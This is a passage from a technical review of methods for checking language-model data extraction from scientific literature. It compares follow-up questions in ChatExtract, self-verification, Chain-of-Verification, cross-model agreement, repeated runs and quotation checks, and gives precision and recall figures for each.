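If errors in the individual answers are independent, the answers need not be very reliable for the sequence of questions to remove most false tables. But independence is too generous an assumption here, because a model that has mistaken an applied pressure for a bulk modulus may well confirm the value, the unit and the material. Each extra question adds less when the answers depend more on a shared misreading.

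Discarding the whole sentence also makes the check much stricter. If a "no" removed only its own row, each row would depend on three answers instead of eight. On the same assumptions, about 34% of the false rows would pass instead of 6%, while the loss of true records would fall from 16% to about 6%. A user who would accept some false records to get more data might prefer this rule, but Polak and Morgan did not test it.

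GPT-4 lost 20 true records, most of them apparently because it wrongly rejected correct entries. At 2.6 records per sentence, that is about eight sentences. Before the follow-up questions, GPT-4 had extracted only one false record from all the passages with data, so a false entry could have justified discarding at most one of those sentences.

### How much the odds improve

The effect of the questions is easiest to see in the odds that a record is true, meaning the number of true records for each false one:

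Odds after checking = odds before checking × (share of true records kept / share of false records kept)

The counts derived earlier from the published percentages give these results:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True records, before and after | 177 → 157 | 140 → 117 |
| Share of true records kept | 89% | 84% |
| False records, before and after | 238 → 16 | 388 → 50 |
| Share of false records kept | 7% | 13% |
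| True records per false record, before and after | 0.74 → 9.8 | 0.36 → 2.3 |
| Improvement in the odds | 13-fold | 6.5-fold |

GPT-3.5, the weaker model, extracted a higher proportion of false records to begin with. Follow-up questions also reduced that proportion less, because the model confirmed more of its false records and rejected more of its true ones.

If the follow-up questions keep the same shares of true and false records, they improve the odds by the same factor however many passages contain data, but the final precision still depends on that number. In a collection where 1% of passages contain data, GPT-4 would start with about one true record for every seven false ones. A 13-fold improvement raises this to about 1.9 true records for each false one, a precision of 65.5%, as calculated earlier. To reach 90%, the odds would need to improve more than 60-fold.

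These shares include records that the program never questioned. In passages with several values, where the follow-up questions apply, GPT-4 kept 84% of the true records it had found and GPT-3.5 kept 76%. We can only give a range for the false records that GPT-4 checked and let through. It runs from zero, if all 16 remaining false records came from the unchecked single-value branch, to about 7%, if none did.

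### Why checking may be easier than extracting

To fill in a table, a model has to find every material and number in the passage, match them and put them in the right columns. Polak and Morgan attribute many errors in passages with several values to the need to relate words to one another in this way. A follow-up question gives the model one candidate to check and allows only two answers.

The yes-or-no format can't be the whole explanation, because the relevance question uses it too. Every false record from a data-free passage began with a sentence that the model had wrongly accepted at that step. Yet when the program asked GPT-4 about particular entries, it rejected most of the false tables. A question that names a material and a number may direct the model to the words that determine the answer, whereas the general relevance question can be answered from the topic of the sentence. This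 would fit the earlier finding that relevant but insufficient text misleads models.

Chance may also play a part. When Polak and Morgan repeatedly gave an early ChatGPT model their first prompt, it nearly always gave the same answer, but in rare and usually ambiguous cases the answer eventually changed. They expected the follow-up questions to correct most of these cases. Asking again is more likely to correct such errors than those where the model misreads a sentence the same way every time.

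Polak and Morgan report the final records but not how often the model answered each question correctly. Their results show that the full set of checks separates true records from false ones quite well, but not which question contributes most.

### Whether the suggestion of doubt matters

Polak and Morgan think the most important feature of ChatExtract is its redundant questions, which suggest that the extracted data may be wrong. They argue that this suggestion leads the model to analyse the text again instead of reinforcing its previous answer. Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), who compare five extraction tools in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, also say that the key to the method is telling the model it may have made mistakes.

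The main comparison can't confirm that expressing doubt caused the improvement, because it removed the follow-up questions altogether. That also removed the second reading of the passage, the focus on one entry at a time and the rule that a single "no" discards everything, any of which could account for much of the improvement. A direct test would word the same questions in two ways, one suggesting a mistake and one neutral, and use both versions on the same tables.

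Such a test would need to count the true records lost as well as the false ones removed. A suggestion of doubt might help a model tell true records from false ones, or it might only make "no" a more likely answer to everything. Pushing a model's hidden states toward declining, as described earlier, had the second effect. ChatExtract's questions as a whole clearly do better than that, but we don't yet know whether the doubt contributes to their success or only causes more true records to be lost.

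An earlier comparison is even harder to interpret. In the first version of their preprint, posted in March 2023, Polak and Morgan tested ChatGPT by typing the prompts into its website by hand. They used 100 sentences with data and 100 without. The model sorted all 200 correctly at the relevance step, so every false record came from a passage that did contain data. For the run without follow-up questions, they went directly to the request for a table. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

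| Passages | Full sequence | Table request only |
|---|---|---|
| One value | 100% / 98.1% | 59.7% / 81.1% |
| Several values | 100% / 87.0% | 92.5% / 90.2% |
| All | 100% / 90.3% | 80.2% / 88.0% |

Precision fell much more in passages with one value than in passages with several, even though the full sequence asks no follow-up questions about single values. In the single-value passages, a request for a table replaced the three separate questions about the value, the unit and the material. In passages with several values, where the full sequence does ask follow-up questions, removing them lowered precision by only 7.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of follow-up questions in this test therefore seems to come from asking for one field at a time.

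The later comparison with GPT-4 avoided this problem by removing the follow-up questions only from the branch for several values. It also used far more sentences without data, so the questions appeared much more valuable. Neither the small early test nor a further trial on 20 sentences with 30 critical cooling rates showed how far precision could fall in a realistic collection. In the further trial, the full sequence extracted 29 values, all correct. On the full set of 110,126 sentences, the later version's precision was 76.9%.

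### Self-verification in GPT-NER

*GPT-NER*, the 2023 system that labelled "Hendrix" as a place, uses a similar check. GPT-3 copies the sentence once for each type of name, such as people or places, and marks the names it finds. Wang and colleagues observed that it still tended to mark too much when the prompt included examples.

They therefore added a second step, which they call self-verification. For the headline about the rare song, the prompt repeats the sentence, followed by the question "Is the word 'Hendrix' in the given sentence a Location entity?", which the model must answer yes or no. Unlike ChatExtract's follow-up questions, this one does not suggest that the label may be wrong.

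In one version of the check, the prompt also includes worked examples, such as a question about "Britain" in a sentence on a political proposal, where the answer is yes, and one about "British" in a sentence on imports of mutton, where it is no. A separately trained model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the program chooses examples by finding the words in the training data whose numbers are closest to those of the word being checked. Wang and colleagues matched words instead of whole sentences because the check concerns a single word, and a sentence on a similar subject might contain no comparable name.

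They tested the method on CoNLL2003, a standard set of English texts with four types of name. These are the results for their best way of choosing examples for the original labelling step:

| Check after labelling | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.54% | 91.40% | 89.97 |
| yes/no question | 89.47% | 91.77% | 90.62 |
| yes/no question with examples | 89.76% | 92.06% | 90.91 |

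The question alone raised the F1 score by 0.65 points, and the examples added another 0.29. On three other datasets, the check with examples improved the score by 0.5 to 0.6 points.

The percentages imply that self-verification cut false labels in CoNLL2003 by only about 11%, from about 118 to 105 for every 1,000 true names. ChatExtract's questions removed 93% of GPT-4's false records. The reason for this difference is unclear because GPT-3 was a weaker model, self-verification asked one question per label instead of a series, and the tasks differed. Some of the remaining errors may also have been hard cases, such as whether an adjective like "British" counts as a place, where asking again is unlikely to change the answer.

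The slight rise in recall is puzzling because a check that only deletes labels can't find new names. GPT-NER searches for each entity type separately and can give the same word two labels. Recall may rise because the right label can count once the check removes the wrong one.

A test on health records found a larger improvement. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) describes a prompt that leads the model through a physician's reasoning, first identifying the patient's main complaint and then extracting details about it. Adding a self-verification step to this prompt raised the F1 score for the complaint's onset from 0.86 to 0.94. The comparison covers only this field. The model also checks itself within a single reply, so the result does not show what a separate follow-up question would achieve.

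### Giving up correct answers

Chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user questions it, and a prompt that suggests a mistake encourages the same behaviour. This also affects ChatExtract. In passages with several values, its follow-up questions removed 16% of the true records GPT-4 had found and 24% of those GPT-3.5 had found. The strict discard rule increases these losses because it removes the whole table when the model wrongly rejects one entry.

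A related objection is that models are poor at correcting themselves without new information. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) tested this on medical questions. A model first judged each answer option true, false or unknown. If it marked any option unknown, a second stage reconsidered all the options for that question using SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology. The researchers then repeated the second stage without the terminology on 100 questions, giving GPT-5.5 only its original reasoning. Its accuracy did not improve significantly, and they concluded that reconsidering alone could not explain the gains seen with SNOMED CT. However, GPT-5.5 was already 91.8% accurate, so a test of this size could have missed a small improvement.

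In data extraction, the prompt contains the evidence needed to settle the question. This only partly answers the objection, because the model had the same passage when it made the mistake. The follow-up question adds no information about alloy Q7, but it can direct the model to a relation in the text that it misread or ignored. The GPT-4 results show that this can work.

A more important difference is that ChatExtract does not need the model to correct anything. In Polak and Morgan's version, a "no" deletes the data, although Ning and colleagues describe the method as letting the model reconsider and correct what it extracted. In *ChatGPT makes materials research much more efficient*, an article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Polak explains that the model "can admit it made a mistake" even if it may not know how to fix it. Deletion is also the only right outcome when the passage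 contains no data. If the program instead asked for the correct bulk modulus, it would again be requesting a value that the passage doesn't contain, and the model might supply another false one.

Deletion loses true records, and some newer systems add a third option. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a verification step that can accept a value, reject it or hold it back. In a run on 43 papers about electro-optic materials, whose optical properties change in an electric field, the step accepted 414 of 816 candidate values, rejected 187 and held back 215.

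The most common published reason for holding or rejecting a value was that the paper had cited it from other work or given it for comparison. This applied to 86 values, of which the system held 54 and rejected 32. Asking whether the number is in the text would not catch these values, because the number is there and may even describe the right property. Whether they count as errors depends on the database. ChatExtract collects every stated value of the property, including those in a paper's introduction, while a database of original measurements has to exclude cited and comparison values. Another 27 values lacked a condition needed to interpret them, such as which member of a series they belonged to, and the system held all of them.

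## Checks in a fresh conversation, by a second model or against quoted text

In ChatExtract, the model that extracted the data also answers the follow-up questions, in the same conversation. A model that has just reported a bulk modulus of 30 GPa for alloy Q7 may tend to confirm that value. Checking in a fresh conversation that leaves out the answer, or with a second model, might make the check more independent. A program can also require a supporting quotation from the model and compare it with the text.

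### A new conversation for every prompt

Polak and Morgan reran ChatExtract on GPT-3.5 with a new conversation for each prompt. Every prompt still contained the passage, but the model's earlier answers were no longer in its context. Overall precision barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%, while recall fell from 65.4% to 54.7%.

The steady precision conceals several changes, which become visible when we convert the percentages into counts:

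| GPT-3.5 records | One conversation | New conversation for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, passages with one value | 46 | 40 |
| Correct, passages with several values | 71 | 58 |
| False, passages with data | 2 | 9 |
| False, data-free passages | 48 | 33 |

Using new conversations removed 15 false records from passages without data, but it also lost 19 correct records and added seven false ones in passages with data.

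Polak and Morgan think recall fell because the model rejects too many correct records when it answers the follow-up questions without the context that connects them. That doesn't easily explain the six records lost from passages with one value, because ChatExtract asks no follow-up questions about those passages. The run changed every step, including the request for the table, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the answer from the checker. A cleaner test would extract the data as usual and move only the follow-up questions to a new conversation. Polak and Morgan ran the test only on GPT-3.5, to save time and money.

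### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions that test the facts in it, answer those questions and then revise the draft. They found that the checking works better when the model can't see the draft while answering the questions. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. The model answered "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

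They compared several ways of answering the questions:

- **Joint:** the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in view.
- **Two-step:** the model answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft.
- **Factored:** the model answers each question in its own prompt, without the draft or the other answers.
- **Factor+revise:** after the factored step, the model compares each answer with the draft and marks contradictions.

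These are the results for Llama 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta. A dash means that they did not report the combination.

| Task | Score | No check | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | precision | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% | – |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | precision | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% | – |
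| Questions with several answers | F1 | 39 | 46 | – | 48 | – |
| Biographies | facts supported | 55.9% | 60.8% | – | 63.7% | 71.4% |

Every version that hid the draft did better than the joint version. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat a false statement it can see in its own earlier text.

The checks also removed correct answers. On the lists of people, the two-step version kept about 64% of the correct names and 23% of the false ones, so the odds that a listed name was correct rose 2.8-fold. ChatExtract's follow-up questions improved GPT-4's odds 13-fold, but GPT-4 was a stronger model and was given the source text.

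### Why the two results differ

Llama 65B had to answer from memory, without a source text, so the draft was the main thing it could copy. In ChatExtract, each prompt repeats the passage, so the model can check the number against the passage whether or not it sees the earlier conversation.

Even in a new conversation, the answer is still in view if the question contains it. ChatExtract asks, in effect, whether 30 GPa is the bulk modulus of alloy Q7, whereas an open question such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" does not mention New York. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes-or-no questions on the Wikipedia lists. When the model answered each question separately, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. With the draft in view, it was 15% for both. In a few examples, they noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a fact in a yes-or-no question whether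 it was true or false, which they offered as an explanation. The three-point difference on 55 lists fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it.

GPT-3.5 returned 31% fewer false records from data-free passages when it couldn't see the earlier conversation, and only 16% fewer correct records overall. But one bad table can contain several false records, so a few passages could account for the difference.

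Neither study tried asking an open question about a passage in a new conversation. For the sentence about alloy Q7, the program could ask what the 30 GPa refers to, without suggesting a bulk modulus. If the model answers that it is the applied pressure, the record is false. But a program can't act on a free answer as easily as on a yes or no, because it would need another step to compare the answer with the record, as in factor+revise.

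### How much a second model can help

Researchers who extract data by hand often have two people do it separately and compare the results. Using two models this way works well only if they make different mistakes.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages contain one record each. Two models both find all 100, but each also returns a false record from 5% of the 9,900 data-free passages. The user keeps only the records that both models return. The result depends on how often the second model repeats a false record from the first:

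| False records the second model repeats | False records kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| no second model | 495 | 17% |
| 5% | 25 | 80% |
| 20% | 99 | 50% |
| 60% | 297 | 25% |
| 100% | 495 | 17% |

The 5% row represents independent errors, because the second model errs on 5% of data-free passages overall. Even this row slightly understates precision, since two models that err independently might return different values. At a repeat rate of 60%, adding the second model doubles the cost but raises precision by only eight percentage points.

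Requiring agreement can also lose true records. If each model finds 90% of them and their omissions are independent, they agree on only 81%.

### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they measure something different from the repeat rates in the table above.

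In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote went against a correct answer on 14.1% of them.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In cases where at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. A user could therefore gain a lot or almost nothing from a second model, depending on the pair.

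Multiple-choice questions make shared errors more likely because they offer only a few wrong answers. But models also share errors when any number is allowed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and, after limiting the influence of extreme values, found a correlation of about 0.65 between the models' average errors on each question. A data-free passage may be closer to a multiple-choice question. The sentence about alloy Q7 contains only one number in gigapascals, so two models that both find a bulk modulus there will probably return the same value.

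Shared errors also make a second model less reliable when it judges a record instead of extracting its own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

### Two models on the same papers

*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus on reports of clinical trials. A living systematic review is a summary of medical evidence that its authors keep updating. Each model extracted 23 items from every report, such as details of the patients and results. On 17 reports not used to develop the prompts, the models gave the same answer for 342 of 391 items, and these shared answers were 94% accurate. On the other 49 items, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the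 time and Claude 50%.

These figures imply that the models gave the same wrong answer about 21 times. GPT-4-turbo made roughly 50 errors and Claude 45. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about six items.

However, nearly all of the shared errors were omissions. The answers the models agreed on had 100% precision and 92% recall. Hallucinations appeared in 2.3% of GPT-4-turbo's answers and 2.8% of Claude's, but in only 0.25% of the shared answers. Agreement therefore filtered out false values much better than the overall accuracy suggests. But the reports all came from a published review, so the study did not test a collection in which most passages are irrelevant.

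The researchers then showed each model the other's answer to the 49 disputed items and asked it to check. The models then agreed on 25 of them, and 76% of these answers were correct. That is an error rate of 24%, compared with 6% for the original agreements. Anyone who uses this step to build a database should record which answers the models agreed on only after seeing each other's work.

Newer models still make mistakes on the same fields. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors were independent, both models would have been wrong on only one or two of the same fields, but they were both wrong on 15. The paper doesn't report how often they gave the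 same wrong value. Some fields are also harder than others for any reader, so even unrelated models make some of the same errors.

Vivekanantha and colleagues report that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of the fields, but their detailed counts add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. Either way, a user without the answers can't tell which model to believe. A person can concentrate on checking the fields where the models differ, but will then miss errors the models share.

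Agreement between models is also a poor substitute for agreement with people. *OpenExtract* (2026) reports a test on ten papers in which three models agreed more with one another than with two human researchers, who agreed much more with each other than with the models. A model and a person may make more independent errors than two models would. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement between GPT-4o and human reviewers, with errors in 5.2% of the data the model extracted.

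### Running the same model several times

A cheaper check is to run one model repeatedly and compare the results. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (2026) describes a system that treats any value appearing in only one or two runs as a likely hallucination and discards it. The system sends values with moderate agreement to a person.

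Repetition removes errors that vary from run to run. But if the model misreads the applied pressure as a bulk modulus every time, the false record is rated fully consistent. Repetition also adds little at a temperature of zero, where the answers hardly change.

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, measured both intermittent and persistent errors. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 18 papers about how calcium binds to a heart protein, and ran each extraction five times. Averaged over the models, 76.4% of the items were right in every run, 19.2% were right in only some runs and 4.4% were wrong in all five. A vote among the runs can correct errors only in the 19.2%.

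A second task was closer to deciding whether a passage contains data. The models read ten papers on brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory. For each of 23 reporting criteria, they answered whether the paper covered it. Two scientists did the same, and these results include only the answers on which the scientists agreed:

| How one model's five runs divided | Majority answer matched the scientists |
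|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 93.2% |
| 4 to 1 | 65.0% |
| 3 to 2 | 55.2% |

A single run that gave a different answer was therefore a strong warning. But 6.8% of the unanimous answers were also wrong, and more runs would probably not have revealed these errors.

Romanov and colleagues also compared running one model five times with running five different models once each. The majority answer matched the scientists' 89.2% of the time with one model and 93.3% with five. Using different models therefore cut disagreements with the scientists by more than a third for the same number of runs. The scientists had disagreed with each other on 20.9% of the criteria, and these excluded cases were probably the hardest.

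Comparing models can also reveal human mistakes. In the calcium study, nearly all the models gave answers that differed from the published data on a few items, and those published values turned out to be wrong. The errors included a wrong conversion factor and a wrong temperature.

### Asking for the supporting words

A checker can also require the model to quote the words that support each item. Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, built this into a series of prompts for medical records, all answered by the same model:

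1. The model extracts a list, such as a patient's diagnoses.
2. An omission prompt asks for anything the list missed.
3. An evidence prompt asks for the words in the record that support each item.
4. A pruning prompt removes items that the quoted words do not support.

In the paper's example, the first list contains only hypertension. The omission prompt correctly adds a mass on the right adrenal gland, but it also wrongly adds liver fibrosis. The words quoted for liver fibrosis show that the doctors had ruled it out, so the last prompt removes it.

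The full series raised the F1 score in every combination of task and model. The figures are before and after:

| Task | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments compared in a clinical trial | 0.342 → 0.456 | 0.419 → 0.530 | 0.512 → 0.575 |
| Medication names | 0.892 → 0.898 | 0.884 → 0.910 | 0.929 → 0.935 |
| ICD-9 codes, MIMIC-III records | 0.593 → 0.619 | 0.652 → 0.678 | 0.431 → 0.435 |
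| ICD-9 codes, MIMIC-IV records | 0.693 → 0.713 | 0.718 → 0.755 | 0.691 → 0.702 |
| ICD-10 codes, MIMIC-IV records | 0.448 → 0.464 | 0.487 → 0.533 | 0.434 → 0.442 |

ICD codes are standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and MIMIC is a collection of hospital records. The paper's text also reports a gain of more than 0.3 for GPT-4 in identifying whether a patient still takes a medication, but its results table omits that task.

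Much of the improvement came from finding missed items, which doesn't help when a passage contains no data. Gero and colleagues tested the steps separately on medication names with text-davinci-003. The omission prompt, which asks what else the text contains, raised recall from 92.8% to 94.6% but lowered precision from 92.9% to 88.1%. The question presupposes that there is something else to find, so this prompt would be risky in a collection where most passages contain no data.

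Pruning without the omission prompt raised precision to 94.9% and lowered recall to 91.6%. It removed roughly 31% of the false items and 1.3% of the correct ones. ChatExtract's questions removed far more of both from GPT-4's output, but the tasks are too different to show which method is better.

The quotations also help a person review the results. For the clinical trials, 93% of the passages GPT-4 cited overlapped with words that human annotators had marked as describing a treatment. An overlap shows that the model cited a relevant passage, but its conclusion could still be wrong.

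### Quotations that lend false support

Katranidis and Barany (2024), in *FaaF* ("Facts as a Function"), tested whether asking for a quotation improves a model's judgement. The model receives a text and a form that lists several statements, and it marks each one true or false according to the text. One version of the form adds the option "not clear from the given passage", which the program counts as false. Another has a space for a supporting quotation before each verdict.

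They prepared 281 statements from correct answers to 50 questions, and people checked which statements other texts supported. The most difficult texts were answers that GPT-3.5 had written from memory. They were on the right subject but supported only 30.6% of the statements. The table gives the share of verdicts on these texts that differed from the human ones:

| Model | True or false | With "not clear" | With quotation | With both |
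|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 22.4% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15.3% | 14.5% | 24.1% | 20.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.1% | 25.9% | 28.2% | 31.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28.8% | 27.7% | 30.6% | 27.4% |

Nearly all the errors were false positives, in which the model accepted a statement that the text did not support. Asking for a quotation reduced GPT-4-turbo's errors by almost a third but increased Claude 3 Opus's by more than half.

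Katranidis and Barany found that requiring a model to quote supporting text has two opposing effects. If the model finds nothing to quote and leaves the space empty, the missing support becomes obvious and it rejects the statement. But it may instead quote something related and treat that as proof. For example, one statement described the human climate niche as the range of climates that had supported people over the past thousand years, but the text defined the term without mentioning any period. Claude 3 Opus quoted the definition and accepted the statement, although it had correctly rejected it when it did not have to quote the text.

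The same could happen with the sentence about alloy Q7. A model that has to justify a bulk modulus of 30 GPa can quote "compressed the annealed alloy Q7 to 30 GPa". The quotation is genuine and contains the material, the number and the unit, but it doesn't support the record because 30 GPa is the pressure applied to the alloy.

The "not clear" option lets the model reject a statement that the text neither confirms nor contradicts. In data extraction, a missing value usually falls into this category, because a paper rarely states that it does not report a property such as the bulk modulus. The option removed about 13 of GPT-4-turbo's errors but only two of Claude 3 Opus's, and it made GPT-3.5 slightly worse. On a second set of texts, with little relevant information, it removed about five errors from each of the two larger models.

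The study also shows that a program can make a check look less accurate than it is by misreading the model's replies. When Katranidis and Barany asked Claude 3 Opus about one statement at a time in an ordinary prompt, it appeared to be wrong on 76.3% of the statements for the less informative texts. This was mainly because the program looked only for the words "true" and "false", and the replies often contained both. With the form, the error rate was 6.7%.

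### Searching the source for the value

A program can check a quotation or a number without using a model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this in a commercial system for business documents.

An exact-match check searches the source for the same characters the model wrote. It catches most fabricated values, but it also rejects a correct value if the model has changed the format, for example by writing 1600 for "1,600" or converting the unit. The program therefore has to put the value and the source text in the same format before comparing them.

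A fuzzy match accepts text that is similar enough to the original, which is useful for names and for scanned pages with misread letters. It is dangerous for numbers, because 160 and 166 differ by one character but are different measurements.

A misassigned value passes both tests, so the system also looks for a label such as "Total:" near the number and gives the value a lower score if the proper label is missing. Răduță and colleagues work for the company that makes the system, and the figures in their example are illustrative, so the paper doesn't show how well this works.

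Labels are more reliable on an invoice than in a research paper. Take an invented sentence:

> To find its bulk modulus, we compressed alloy Q7 to 30 GPa.

The words "bulk modulus" appear near the number, but the number is the applied pressure, so a check for nearby words would accept the false record. It might also reject a true record if the paper introduces the property in one sentence and gives its value in the next.

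Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, tested exact checks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, running on a laptop. The model read papers that simulate two-dimensional materials and reported which settings each simulation used, with a supporting sentence for each setting. The program accepted the sentence if all of it, or any six consecutive words, appeared in the paper. A second check deleted any number that did not appear in the paper.

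The number check deleted 51 values, or 16.4% of those it could test. Some were well-known constants that the model had apparently memorized, such as the spacing of atoms in one form of carbon, which it reported for papers about other materials. Others were invented energies that formed smooth series. When the output format required a number that the paper did not give, the model sometimes filled in 0.0 or 1.0.

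After these checks, 95.7% of the settings that the model marked as reported were in the paper, according to an expert's labels. Recall was 67.3%, mainly because the model missed settings that the papers did report. The 95.7% figure measures only whether the paper reported the setting. The model correctly named eight of ten software packages in the labelled papers.

Sharma ran the model three times on each paper and kept any setting that passed the quotation check in at least one run, which raised the total from 440 in the best run to 475. Sharma did not use a majority vote because some runs failed and returned nothing for a whole paper, and a vote would have counted each failure as evidence that the settings were absent. Keeping settings from a single run is safe only to the extent that the check catches false values, and Sharma notes that it always passes a genuine sentence attached to the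 wrong setting.

One such error reached the later stages. A paper gave a measurement for a compound of silicon and sulphur, and the system recorded it as a measurement of pure silicon. The quotation was real and the number was correct. Sharma found the mistake only by inspecting the result by hand.

Searching for the number probably catches fewer errors with larger models, because they seldom copy numbers wrongly. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compared six models on tables from ten papers and found that they generally agreed on the numbers and differed mainly in which rows they extracted. In Romanov and colleagues' calcium study, the models found the two binding constants correctly in at least 99% of cases, but identified the measured form of the protein in only 80.7%. They also returned between 1.9 and 3.6 extra rows for each one expected, with data that came from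 the papers but did not answer the question.

The cold-spray project *HUGO-CS* had similar errors. It extracted 77 experiments, of which 69 matched the human records. In many of the other eight, the numbers were real measurements that the model had grouped wrongly or should have left out.

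## How the checks perform on other models and whole documents

With follow-up questions, GPT-4 reached 90.8% precision on a prepared set of sentences about one property. Someone building a database usually starts from whole papers, may use a different model, and doesn't know in advance which papers contain data. Ning and colleagues, who work independently of Polak and Morgan, tested ChatExtract under those conditions as part of a five-tool comparison published in December 2025.

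### Band gaps in 200 random papers

The property was the band gap, the energy an electron in a solid needs before it can carry current, usually given in electronvolts (eV). Ning and colleagues drew 200 papers at random from 93,391 materials-science preprints posted between 2000 and 2024, and also downloaded the published journal version of each. Two researchers extracted the band gaps by hand, then rechecked their work wherever a tool disagreed and occasionally corrected it. Of the published versions, 37 contained a total of 220 band gaps and the other 163 contained none.

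The five tools came in twelve variants. ChemDataExtractor relies on rules, and BERT-PSIE chains three small trained models. ChatExtract ran with three models that anyone can download. LangChain splits a paper into chunks and gives the model the ten that best match a query. It ran with the same three models, each with two ways of measuring the match, for six variants. The fifth tool was Kimi, an online chatbot.

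Ning and colleagues scored strictly, counting a false positive if a paper gave a band gap as "~1.4" and the tool returned 1.4. One paper reported three band gaps for three states of the same compound. Nearly all the LangChain variants found the three numbers but left out the states, so all three records counted as false.

They sorted the false records into seven classes:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
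| Value exists in the paper but is not a band gap | 461 |
| Material exists but the paper gives no band gap for it | 394 |
| Description of the material is incomplete | 294 |
| Hallucination: material or value absent from the paper | 265 |
| Value is inexact, such as a missing "~" | 114 |
| Wrong unit | 40 |
| Values of two materials swapped | 14 |

The twelve variants produced 1,126 false records, and each record could fall into two classes. The first and fourth rows correspond roughly to misassigned and fabricated values. Searching each paper for the extracted material and value would have caught only about a quarter of the false records, because the rest used words and numbers that appeared in the paper. However, these counts mostly describe one weak model, since the three variants that used Llama2 13B, a small model from Meta, produced 712 of the false records.

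### Null-Precision

Ning and colleagues also introduced a score for the papers without data:

Null-Precision = empty papers from which the tool extracted nothing / all empty papers

Statisticians call this ratio specificity, which is different from precision. A tool that never extracted anything would score 100%. The ratio is also calculated from papers instead of records, so a paper that contains no data lowers it by the same amount whether the tool extracts one false record from it or twenty.

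These are the results for the published versions, with LangChain's better matching method. Time is relative to the fastest tool.

| Tool and model | Records | Correct | Precision | Recall | Null-Precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatExtract, Llama2 13B | 424 | 29 | 7% | 13% | 58% | 102 |
| ChatExtract, Llama3.1 70B | 52 | 25 | 48% | 11% | 98% | 252 |
| ChatExtract, Qwen2.5 14B | 99 | 43 | 43% | 20% | 97% | 65 |
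| LangChain, Llama2 13B | 168 | 16 | 10% | 7% | 64% | 5 |
| LangChain, Llama3.1 70B | 75 | 34 | 45% | 15% | 94% | 18 |
| LangChain, Qwen2.5 14B | 83 | 28 | 34% | 13% | 94% | 5 |
| ChemDataExtractor | 47 | 20 | 43% | 9% | 100% | 185 |
| BERT-PSIE | 54 | 21 | 39% | 10% | 99% | 1 |
| Kimi | 153 | 41 | 27% | 19% | 99% | – |

ChemDataExtractor's time is misleadingly high because the researchers had to run it through compatibility software.

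With Llama2 13B, ChatExtract still returned false records from about 68 of the 163 empty papers despite its follow-up questions, and 395 of its 424 records were false. LangChain, which asks no follow-up questions, did slightly better on empty papers with the same model. A model that can't distinguish a band gap from another number when it extracts a record is likely to confirm the record when asked about it. With Qwen2.5 14B, which is about the same size but much more capable, ChatExtract returned false records from only five empty papers.

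A whole paper also gives a model many chances to make a mistake. The papers in Polak and Morgan's cooling-rate collection averaged about 160 sentences. If the band-gap papers were as long and errors were independent, a Null-Precision of 58% would mean that the model produced a false record for about one in 300 data-free sentences. At 97%, the rate would be about one in 5,000. GPT-4 with follow-up questions produced a false record for about one in 570 data-free sentences in the bulk modulus papers. Qwen2.5 14B is hardly better than GPT-4 at reading papers, so the difference probably comes from the text. A random materials paper may contain nothing that looks like a band gap, while papers chosen for their bulk moduli contain many similar quantities.

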